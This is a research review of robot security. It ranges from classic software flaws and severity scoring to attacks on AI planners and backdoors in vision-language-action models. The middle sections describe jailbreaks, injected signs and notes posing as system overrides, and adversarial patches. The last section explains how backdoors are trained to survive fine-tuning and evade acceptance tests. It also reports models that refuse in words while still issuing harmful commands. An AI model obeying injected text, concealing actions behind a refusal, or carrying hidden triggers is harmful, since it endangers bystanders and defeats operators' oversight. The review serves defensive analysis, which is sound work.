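The security company IOActive comes closest to a comparison over time. In 2017 two of its researchers assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTech and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws. Fortune (2017) described the company's video of a small NAO robot that laughs maniacally and stabs a tomato with a screwdriver. The video was partly a joke, but the researchers also took control of industrial arms, which are much more powerful. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a review by one of the researchers, describes the accidental death of a woman at a car-parts plant in Alabama when an industrial robot restarted. The researchers argued that an attacker could cause the same thing on purpose.

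In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware, malicious software that disables a machine until the owner pays, on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots. The ransomware interrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset, so the owner couldn't wipe them. Alias Robotics' *Research papers* lists a later example, Akerbeltz, for industrial robots. Researchers wrote both programs to show that extortion was possible.

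The 2026 review covers 38 flaws in three consumer robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) found them with the help of an AI agent, as they report in *Cybersecurity AI*. That is nearly 13 flaws per robot, compared with roughly four in 2017. The researchers examined different kinds of robot with a different method, and an AI agent can search more thoroughly in the same time, so the higher figure does not show that robots have become three times worse.

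The kinds of flaw are more informative than the number. In 2017 IOActive found network services without a login, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates, and in 2026 it found all of these again. It thinks attackers now need less skill, however, because an AI system can supply much of the knowledge of robot software that used to keep most people out. IOActive sells security assessments of robots, but the repeated flaws are concrete enough that this conflict of interest matters little.

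The paper's claim that makers treat researchers no better than before is weaker. In 2017, four of six makers replied to researchers, two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw got a patch more than a year later. In 2026, Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, answered that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. But Unitree and DJI have both recently paid researchers for reporting flaws. The industry now seems divided, and a buyer can learn how a maker handles reports by asking for its disclosure policy.

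### Scoring a flaw that can injure someone

A severity score is meant to show which flaws to fix first. CVSS does this reasonably well for office computers, but its base score leaves out injury. Take a robot arm with a network service that requires no login and gives a stranger full control of the arm's computer. In CVSS version 3.1, each answer about the flaw has a fixed weight:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
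|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker start? | Any network | 0.85 |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | All | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | All | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | All | 0.56 |

The first four weights give the ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The other three give the impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. This assumes that the damage stays within the arm's own computer; CVSS uses a slightly different formula if it spreads. If the attacker has to be on the same local network, the first weight drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8.

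The same arm could have two smaller flaws that anyone on any network can exploit. One lets a stranger watch through the camera, which affects only confidentiality. The other lets him swing the arm but read nothing, which affects only integrity. Confidentiality and integrity have the same weight, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 in both cases. Both flaws therefore score 7.5, although the second is surely more dangerous to a worker standing beside the arm.

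The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), to which IOActive contributed in 2018, also considers whether a flaw endangers people, so it should rank the arm flaw above the camera flaw. According to Alias Robotics, RVSS takes account of downstream effects, third-party components and the robot's environment as well. These factors matter for one of the MiR flaws, a default password on the robot's safety controller, which is made by the German company SICK. Anyone who knew the password could disable safety features, and the robot might then no longer stop for a person. Other robots with the same SICK part may need checking, and the danger is greater in a busy corridor than in a fenced-off area.

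The advisories on Unitree's and Ghost Robotics' machines give only CVSS scores, so most buyers will never see an RVSS score. Ratings of a flaw's safety impact are also often untested judgements. The Robotic Hacking Community considers that 81 of its 255 robot records (31.8%) could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this is its own analysis. *CPExploiter*, by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, reports that 76.3% of studies of cyber-attacks on drones confirmed the flaw without testing whether it could cause meaningful physical harm.

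Neither system predicts whether anyone will attack. CVE-2026-8153, a real flaw in Universal Robots' arms, let attackers run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. Vulners, a search engine for flaws, gives it the same 9.8 score as the worked example but lists an EPSS value of only 0.015. This is a statistical estimate that attackers have about a 1.5% chance of trying to exploit the flaw within 30 days. It may be too low, because it relies on recorded attacks and few people watch for attacks on robot arms.

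### Scores for whole robots

Surve and colleagues, who devised the seven-layer model, also tried to score complete robots. SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU, and Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, scored between 39.9% and 79.5%, where a higher score means better security.

The researchers start with the 39 kinds of attack from their review. They give each a likelihood and an impact between 0 and 1, and multiply the two to get its severity. For example, an attack that endangers people or property has an impact of 0.8, so if its likelihood is 0.5, its severity is 0.4. If an attack can't apply to a particular robot, its severity is set to zero. The researchers then use a list of 35 defences to estimate how well the robot's defences counter each remaining attack, and combine everything into one percentage.

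The likelihood estimates are the weakest part. They come from past CVEs, threat reports and expert opinion, so gaps in the flaw records affect them too, and there are hardly any real attacks on humanoids to check them against. The researchers ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether small errors would change the result, but not whether the experts were right.

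A percentage also averages over many attacks, while an intruder needs only one that works. A year after the G1 EDU was scored, UniBLEed alone was enough to take it over. The scores are useful as a checklist of missing defences, but a ten-point difference is not a good reason for a hospital or police force to buy one robot over another.

### Accidents, pranks and crimes

Some people have gained access to robots by accident. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found the DJI Romo flaw of February 2026 while trying to steer his new vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the servers also treated him as the owner of other people's vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched their live video, listened through their microphones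 and seen maps of people's homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

DJI said it had already found the problem in late January, and it installed fixes automatically on 8 and 10 February. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that other concerns remained at the time, including access to video without a PIN. Azdoufal had no hostile intent and found the flaw by accident, which suggests that someone looking for it could have found it too.

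The best-known malicious case is from May 2024, when strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. Australia's ABC News reported that the intruders shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one vacuum to chase its owner's dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other sites. That may not be the whole explanation, because the camera also had a PIN, and researchers had already shown how to get around it. The intruders seem to have wanted to frighten people rather than make money.

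There appears to be no well-documented case of criminals taking over robots for profit. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* counts 34 CVEs for Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Attack code is publicly available for 22 of them, but none of the 34 is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. None of MiR's seven CVEs is in it either.

However, the catalogue misses a lot. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the security firm Securin studied water-industry equipment and found 20 exploited flaws that the catalogue lacked. Attackers had also compromised at least 75 controllers that had default passwords or none. Their maker, Unitronics, had only two relevant advisories. Attackers could take over a robot with a factory password in the same way, without exploiting any CVE.

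Criminals attack machines that have physical effects. Doyle reports in *Unpatched Danfoss AK-SM Flaw CVE-2026-129713 Added to CISA KEV* that CISA added four flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers to its catalogue after attacks on European supermarkets spoiled food. The lack of similar cases for robots is probably due more to their small numbers than to their security. Surve and colleagues cite a scan that found just over 100 ROS systems open to the internet, whereas Securin counted 791 exposed controllers of a single Rockwell model in November 2026.

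### Checking claims of attacks "in the wild"

Security companies say that a flaw is "exploited in the wild" when attackers use it against real victims. When they make such claims about robots, the evidence is often a demonstration. VicOne says it has tracked more than 20 "Physical AI security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months, but this total includes both attacks and flaws that may never have been used. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes robots that were hijacked through voice commands and short-range radio and then passed the attack to nearby machines. Those hijackings took place on stage at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai.

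Public incident lists can also blur the difference between demonstrations and attacks. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) records that Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, steered mowers in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, says the flaws "directly led to harms". The editor was in real danger, but during a demonstration, so counting such entries as attacks would overstate how many attacks have occurred.

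The security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving internet-connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that almost all the attacks aimed at specific devices targeted routers and cameras. Zscaler stopped these attempts on its customers' networks, so they were not successful break-ins, and none of the products named in the article is a robot.

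The most common technique in the data was command injection, the same kind of flaw that gave UniPwn root access, and attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. Most of the malware belonged to Mirai, which takes over poorly protected devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Many robots run Linux, as routers and cameras do, so this kind of malware could infect a robot even if the attackers didn't know it was one. The owner might notice only a slow connection, and the infection would probably never be counted as an attack on a robot.

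## How can words, signs and images redirect the AI that steers a robot?

The attacks described so far exploit software that accepts commands from strangers. If an AI plans the robot's actions, an attacker can also change the plan with text on a poster, without connecting to the robot.

A planner receives the operator's order and the robot's observations as a single input. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which one component converts the order into numbers, another converts the camera image into numbers of the same kind, and a language model processes both together. The model may well be able to distinguish the two, but nothing forces it to take instructions only from the order. Its maker can't simply forbid it to act on text it sees, because a useful robot should respect an "out of order" notice on a lift or a road worker's stop sign.

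*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) measured how well GPT-4o-mini distinguishes orders from observations. A robot in a simulated kitchen had to put food in the fridge, and the researchers added an instruction to break a mug and an egg. The robot carried out 50% of the breakages when the instruction was in the order, but only 20% when it was among the observations. The researchers then reworded the instruction as a notice that both items were contaminated. With this wording, the robot carried out 60% of the breakages when the notice was in the order and 70% when it was among the observations. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the 10-point difference means little, but a plausible reason evidently made the model stop treating instructions among the observations with more caution.

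Attacks on these models fall into three groups. In a jailbreak, the person giving the orders words them so that the model does something its maker trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody else introduces an instruction that conflicts with the operator's legitimate order. An adversarial patch is a picture, with or without words, that a computer has adjusted until it changes the model's output. Each calls for a different defence, since checking the operator's identity doesn't stop a jailbreak by the operator, and hiding all text from the robot doesn't stop a patch.

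### Jailbreaks

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot jailbreak must produce commands that the robot can execute, not just forbidden text. Many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the model invents functions that the robot doesn't have.

BadRobot, a 2024 study, was among the first to examine the problem systematically. One of its methods presented a harmful request as part of a role-play, such as a film scene. The study also found that a model could refuse a request in words and still issue the commands to carry it out, so an operator who only listened to the robot would think it had declined.

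RoboPAIR, from the same year, automated jailbreaking with a language model that rewrites a request until the robot's model complies. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, reports that RoboPAIR succeeded in all five attempts per test, a result still compatible with a true success rate of about 50%. Both studies included real robots, so the jailbreaks were not limited to simulators.

### Signs that override the planner

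A sign with an order on it often fails to redirect the AI. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, pedestrians were crossing, so a driving model ignored a sign with an order to proceed. When the sign showed the same word in different colours, the model drove on.

The CHAI attack searches for signs that can redirect the robot's AI. A language model proposes short phrases, tries them on the target model and uses the failures to improve them. A second program then tests combinations of phrase and colours on several images at once, so that the sign works from more than one camera angle. The attacker never touches the robot, but must know the planner's task and standing instructions and be able to query the same model beforehand.

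The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, on images they hadn't used to design the signs. The images came from simulators and a public driving dataset. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
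| Drone looks for a particular police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car decides what to do in traffic | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL made the attacker's choice in a third of the traffic scenes even without the attacker's sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points there. The paper gives its top success rate as 93% in the conclusion and 95.5% in the introduction, but the highest rate in its main results is 92.5%, on images used in designing the attack.

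In a more realistic simulation, the drone flew the whole approach. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign, it went to the roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

The researchers also printed signs and tested them with a small robot car that had another vehicle directly in front of it. GPT-4o wrongly decided to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside it. For InternVL the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates seem to count the models' decisions on photographs from the car's camera rather than actual collisions. They show that the attack still works with printed signs and in poor light. In one case GPT-4o's response stated that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

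A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. Signs with badly chosen words and optimised colours misled GPT-4o on the landing task 6% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain colours raised this to 26%, and optimising both raised it to 73%. Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish-English signs also worked on the driving model, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the robot follows.

Burbano and colleagues discuss filters and further training as defences but didn't test them. They doubt that a robot in a public street could accept instructions only from known people, because it may have to obey a stranger directing traffic.

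### Printed notices, and three defences

An attacker may not need an optimiser. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, laid ordinary printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They wrote 20 attack texts and photographed each in three arrangements of the table. They gave each photograph to three models with three versions of the order. One version named the right basket, another also named the fruit, and the last spelled out the whole sorting rule. They ran each combination ten times and included a harmless "Have a nice day!" note for comparison, for a total of 5,670 trials. The models only wrote plans, which no robot carried out.

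The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused an error of the kind the attacker wanted. These averages hide large differences between the texts:

- Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked.
- Notes that posed as a system update, an operator's override or a safety rule worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the order.
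- Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated a rule. They then succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the most detailed order had the highest overall attack rate, though operators might expect more detail to make an order safer.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. It had read the text and followed it, so better text recognition wouldn't help. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to the notes, and that a more conspicuous note might succeed. But in their data, Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about 345 trials and obeyed it in 90, so it refused roughly four times out of five when it mentioned the note. By the same calculation, Gemini refused about 42% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. These shares are rough because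 the explanations were sorted by keyword, but inattention doesn't seem to be the only reason for Qwen's advantage.

The researchers then tested three defences against all 20 texts. The first was a warning, added to the planner's instructions, to ignore any text in the scene. The second was a separate query in which the same model checked the finished plan against the original order and corrected it. The third used text-recognition software to find writing in the image and paint over it before the image reached the planner.

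| Attack success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text painted over | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task doesn't require reading, so the experiment couldn't reveal their main drawback. A robot that can't see text can't find a numbered shelf or check a medicine label, and one that follows the warning strictly may ignore a sign about a wet floor. The second check leaves the robot able to read, but it adds another model query to every plan, and the checking model receives the same note and could be misled by it too. Painting over text is the best of the three defences for a robot that never needs to read, but it would probably be unacceptable in a hospital.

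The perfect score also calls for some caution because the notes were clearly printed and always in the same place, and nobody tried to write one that the text-recognition software would miss. The tested models are also well behind the best of late 2026, whose rates may be quite different, but a robot can run on an old model for years.

### Text, speech and false obstacles on a ROS 2 robot

Dorzhiev traced injected instructions through to a robot's movement commands. A simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot running ROS 2, read labels on objects and passed the text to a language model, which chose between two zones. Each attack label named the correct zone, then added text meant to redirect the robot to the other one. One label included an order to ignore the model's earlier instructions, another imitated a system message, and the third imitated the hidden markers that separate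 instructions in a model's input.

Without an attack, all five models chose the right zone every time. Llama 3.3 70B and the far smaller Gemma 3n followed all three attack labels in all 100 runs. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed the open request to ignore instructions but always followed the two imitations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three labels in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. Buyers therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer.

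The rates are limited evidence about other robots because the simulated robot got its legitimate orders from the same labels, so its model was supposed to obey text on objects. A robot that receives its task from a logged-in operator could at least compare the label with that task. The 100 runs also repeated the same few sentences with the models' randomness turned down, so they measure how consistently a model obeys one sentence, not how many different sentences would fool it.

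The attacks also worked through speech. Dorzhiev generated spoken versions, which speech-recognition software turned into text for DeepSeek. The software completely garbled the imitation markers, yet the model still went to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs. The remaining run timed out.

The last test replaced the LiDAR readings with invented ones. The model treated them as real every time, and stopped the robot when they showed obstacles on seven sides even though the way ahead was clear. To do this, an attacker must already be able to send messages inside the robot's network, and could use that access to drive the motors directly. Faking the readings is stealthier, because the robot's records would show a sensible reaction to an obstacle. Switching on DDS authentication blocks this attack.

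Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text and speech. It checks for suspicious words and for messages that name both zones, and sends some doubtful cases to a second language model. The filter stopped all the known attacks. Against 19 disguised versions, it failed in 58 of 570 trials, almost entirely because of two texts. One used a synonym that wasn't on the word list, and the other split its words with hyphens. The first stage flagged neither text, so they never reached the second model.

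In a small test, the filter let through all 20 harmless orders, but each of them mentioned only one zone. An order to carry a box from zone A to zone B mentions two, so the filter would block it, which would be a serious drawback for a delivery robot.

### One planner for several robots

Some systems use one planner for a whole team of robots, which gives an injected instruction another way to spread. Nagaraja and colleagues showed the contamination notice to only one of two simulated kitchen robots, Alice and Bob. When Alice received it, Bob carried out at least one of the harmful actions in all five runs, although nothing in Bob's own observations mentioned them. Alice never carried out any of the harmful actions when Bob received the notice.

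This happened because the planner made one query for both robots, with Alice's observations first, so her notice was already in the model's input when it chose Bob's action. No malicious program passed between the robots, and securing the radio link between them wouldn't have helped.

In three of the five runs with Alice as the target, the team broke at least one of the objects and still put all the food away. An operator who checked only whether the job was finished would have noticed nothing wrong. Querying the model separately for each robot reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the robots still shared a memory and a task list. It also multiplies the number of queries, and each robot's action is no longer based directly on what the others see.

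### Safe movements that nobody authorised

A planner can also be wrong without being dangerous. For example, a hospital robot taking medicine to nurse station 101 might read a notice that all deliveries now go to station 103. The robot can reach 103 without bumping into anyone, so the trip would pass a safety check for collisions.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a check for this case. The operator approves and digitally signs a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. A conventional program then checks every action the planner proposes against the signed mission and rejects anything outside it. Text from a camera can inform the planner but can't change the mission. This is one of several limits that a maker can enforce outside the model.

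The planners proposed an unauthorised action 109 times in 240 attempts with injected instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 23 times and Qwen2.5 7B 86 times, in 120 attempts each. The check rejected all 109 actions. It worked equally well with both models because it doesn't depend on their judgement.

There is still little evidence about how useful the check is. It allowed all seven legitimate actions in a hand-made test, but the researchers used neither a robot nor a simulator. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If station 101 really has closed, the robot has to stop and wait for someone to sign a new mission. The operator must also think of every condition in advance. In an early test, the check allowed a return to base that it should have blocked, because nobody had written into the mission that the robot could return only when its battery was low.

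### What happened in Shanghai

At GEEKCon in late 2025, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of the security research group DARKNAVY took control of a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they exploited a flaw in the built-in AI agent of the robot, which cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, citing Yicai Global, the robot then used short-range radio to take over a second one within minutes, even though the second had no network connection.

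The researchers' own account supports the general story. In the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, their CCC talk that December, Qu lists weaknesses in the radios, cloud services and on-board AI agents of modern humanoids and warns that attackers could use them to hijack robots remotely. The talk's subtitle describes a path from an AI jailbreak to remote takeover.

Reports disagree on the details. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a page by the investment firm Activant Capital, says the robot hit a mannequin over the head, but Gadget Review's *When Robots Start Hacking Each Other* says the researchers made it swing at a journalist. Neither report is first-hand, so it seems fair to conclude that the robot made a violent movement on command, but not to say who or what the target was. Activant Capital also writes that the attack spread to "other robots" and created a botnet, a network of hijacked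 machines, whereas Slashdot describes only one other robot.

Speech compromised the first robot, and radio carried the attack to the second, much as in the Bluetooth takeovers of other Unitree robots. Headlines about a voice command that spreads between robots combine these two attacks. The spoken attack is the more unusual one. The signs and notices in the experiments above produced a bad plan, which ends when the robot gets a new one. Here, the AI agent presumably had enough access to the robot's computer that an attacker could take over the machine by talking to it. A signed mission offers little protection once an intruder controls the computer that checks it. Makers should therefore give a conversational agent as few permissions as possible, so that nothing a visitor says to it can change the robot's software.

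### Patches against vision-language-action models

Against a VLA, an attacker can use a picture to push the robot's movements themselves towards a chosen action. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, start with an ordinary picture and a target action, such as keeping the arm still. They insert the picture into many camera images from different tasks, let the model predict an action for each, and measure how far the predictions are from the target:

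L = (1/B) × Σ over images × Σ over parts of the action of w × (predicted − target)²

B is the number of images, and w is the weight of each part of the action: 1 for moving the arm, 0.5 for rotating it and 0.2 for the gripper. The program repeatedly makes slight changes to the picture to reduce L until the model reliably predicts the target action. An image generator keeps the result looking like a normal picture.

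How the program finds the next change depends on its access to the model. With full access, it can calculate which change will reduce the error fastest (using a slightly different error measure). With access only to the outputs, it has to experiment. Han and colleagues' program tried 2,048 variations at each of 100 steps, about 205,000 in total, and moved towards those that worked best. A maker that keeps its model on its own servers could notice or limit so many queries. If the model is public, the attacker can run a private copy, and nobody else will see the queries.

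Han and colleagues tested two public models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on simulated tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that failed.

| Picture in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Patch made from outputs only | 86.0% | 100% |
| Patch made with full access | 100% | 100% |

The paper counts all these failures as attack successes, but OpenVLA failed almost 40% of the time with a harmless picture in view. The patch made from outputs alone therefore raised the failure rate by about 46 percentage points. A set of results labelled "physical" also comes from the simulator, using patches that the researchers designed with a model trained on recordings of real robots.

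Researchers tested a printed patch on a real Franka robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This shows that the attack can work on a physical robot, but not how often it succeeds. The researchers also report that the patches kept working against common defences that alter the camera image before it reaches the model.

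A patch made for one model may fail on another. Many VLAs must find the robot's own arm in the image before they can move it, and Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *VLA-Hijack* to try to make a patch that works across models. Their patch makes the model overlook the real arm and treat the patch as the arm. They designed it on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on 11 other models in simulation, where on average 62% of tasks failed.

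Three of those 11 were close relatives of the original, and almost every task failed on them. The failure rate rose from 5% to 74% on four versions of UniVLA, which has a different design, but only from 8% to 21% on four versions of CronusVLA. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on how closely the model resembles a public one.

Removing the patch may not undo the damage. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, digitally inserted patches into a simulated robot's camera images and removed them after a short time. After about two seconds of attack, the robot could complete only 36% of its tasks, compared with 96% after a random pattern of the same size. By then it had moved its arm or the objects into positions from which it couldn't recover. Random errors as large as those caused by the patch left 90% of the tasks achievable.

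Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on that helps the robot recover while the patch is still in view. They mixed normal examples into its training to preserve the robot's ordinary skills. The add-on raised the share of completed tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% when it was switched on after 0.4 seconds, but it helped much less when switched on later. It can't detect a patch, and a guard would usually take too long to notice and remove one. Another system would therefore have to recognise the attack and activate the add-on within a fraction of a second.

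## Can a robot's AI model be sabotaged before it is installed?

An attacker can train a backdoor into a robot's AI model before it is installed. The model then does its job normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mug on a table. The signs and patches in the previous section, by contrast, mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have carried out backdoor attacks on several vision-language-action models (VLAs), both in simulation and on real robot arms.

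### From training data to the robot

Many robot makers start with a published base model, which has learned general skills from a large collection of recordings, and fine-tune it by training it further on recordings of their own robot. The base model may itself derive from others. For example, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 incorporates Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which derives from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes this chain while announcing support for GR00T in LeRobot, the company's free toolkit for training and running robot models. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with these models, but a robot maker that uses GR00T has to trust everyone in the chain.

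| Stage | Who could tamper | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who contributes recordings or edits their labels | Add examples in which an object appears and the robot does the wrong thing |
| Base model | The publisher's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Train a backdoor into the model before release |
| Fine-tuning | The robot maker's staff, or a company that trains the model for them | Change the data or the training method |
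| Server that runs the model | Anyone who gains control of it | Swap the model, or alter the movements it sends |

A foreign state could also put pressure on a supplier at any of these stages. The risk continues after delivery. LeRobot can upload recordings from working robots for the next round of training, so a tampered recording could reach a model that was clean when the customer bought it.

A digital signature helps only partly, because a publisher that doesn't know about a backdoor would still sign the model. Inspecting the model doesn't help much either, because it consists of billions of numbers, called weights, rather than program code that an engineer could read.

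### How a backdoor is trained

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a second error to the usual one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, use this formula:

L = (average error on normal examples) + λ × (average error on examples with the trigger)

The error is the distance between the model's action and a target action, which is the correct action for normal examples and the attacker's chosen action for examples with the trigger. The number λ sets how much weight the examples with the trigger have in L. L is small only if the model does well on both kinds of example, so a successful backdoor leaves the robot's ordinary skills almost intact.

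*BadVLA* (2025) achieved this without specifying a harmful action. The researchers first trained only the part of the model that processes camera images, so that it represented normal images as before but images with the trigger very differently. On a scale where 1 means the same, the similarity between the representations of an image with the trigger and one without it fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The researchers then froze that part and trained the rest of the model on normal images only. Because the rest was never trained on the altered representations, the robot moved erratically when the trigger appeared. The arm started normally and gradually drifted off course, which an observer could easily mistake for clumsiness.

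Other attacks teach the robot a specific wrong action. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, tested two of them. In GoBA, tampered demonstrations teach the robot to pursue a different goal when it sees a particular box. In DropVLA, the robot opens its gripper when the order contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the camera image. People tend to say "carefully" when a load is fragile or dangerous, so this trigger could cause serious damage.

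### Why acceptance tests miss it

A buyer normally tests a robot on typical tasks and counts how often it succeeds. A backdoored model passes because its training rewarded it for doing those tasks well. The test can reveal the backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. Suppose that the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 scenes and the buyer tests 500 scenes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them includes the trigger is

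1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 = 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. To raise the chance to 95%, the buyer would have to test about 30,000 scenes.

Even if the trigger appears during testing, the buyer may not recognise what happened. A model that succeeds at 95% of its tasks fails about 25 times in 500 even without sabotage, and few people would investigate a 26th failure. An attacker who knows the test site can also choose a trigger object that isn't there, so it has no chance of appearing during the test.

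The attacker has a similar problem, though, because a hundred robots that each see 1,000 new scenes a day would encounter the same trigger about ten times a day, and someone might eventually notice the pattern. A backdoor meant to stay hidden for years therefore needs a trigger much rarer than a coloured mug.

### Does fine-tuning erase it?

In simulation, BadVLA's backdoors worked almost every time. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed at its task, even if the attacker did not choose what it did instead. On the public model OpenVLA, the average success rate was 98.3% with a block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a red mug and 96.1% with a red stick. When the pixel block was the trigger but was absent, the tampered models still completed 95% to 97% of tasks, compared with 95% to 98% for untampered ones. On a second model, SpatialVLA, the attack succeeded in 87.5% to 100%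 of cases, depending on the task.

The robot maker's own fine-tuning might erase these backdoors, so Zhou and colleagues designed an attack, INFUSE, to survive it. They fine-tuned an untampered model on several sets of recordings and measured which parts changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle movement. The researchers then trained the backdoor into only the more stable parts, using objects such as a blue mug as triggers, and fine-tuned the tampered model on clean recordings, as a robot maker would.

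The table shows the results after this fine-tuning, including those for BadVLA, which Zhou and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Model | Tasks completed, untampered | Tasks completed, INFUSE without trigger | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated | 96.4% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated | 96.8% | 90.7% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated | 42.7% | 40.8% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
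| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

On OpenVLA-7B, the attack's success after fine-tuning depended heavily on which parts of the model the researchers trained the backdoor into. The attack succeeded only 42.2% of the time when they used the whole model, and 10.8% when they used the parts that change most. On π0.5, the backdoor lowered the robot's task completion rate without the trigger by about six percentage points. A buyer could notice this drop only by comparing the model with an untampered copy.

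The result for the real arm is less dramatic than its attack success rate of about 79% suggests. When the task was to knock an object over, the tampered robot succeeded in 44% of attempts without the trigger and 8% with it, compared with 46% and 45% for an untampered model. The attack success rate combines these figures: (1 − 8/45) × (44/46) ≈ 79%. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the robot failed more than half the time even without it, so the test provides little evidence about whether an operator would notice.

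The two papers report different results for BadVLA. Its developers also fine-tuned their tampered models for new tasks and reported average success rates of 90.6% to 97.9% after fine-tuning, far above the 31.7% to 45.2% in the table. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the customer's fine-tuning. This could explain the gap if BadVLA's developers kept the tampered part frozen in their test, as they did when they planted the backdoor. The backdoor's location alone doesn't explain the gap, because in OpenVLA it is in a part that Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. In any case, INFUSE shows that a robot maker can't rely on fine-tuning to clean a model it doesn't trust.

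### Detecting and removing a backdoor

None of these studies reports a backdoored robot model in actual use, and there appears to be no public case. This is only weak reassurance, because detectors designed for VLAs are very new and few operators would suspect a backdoor when a robot drops something.

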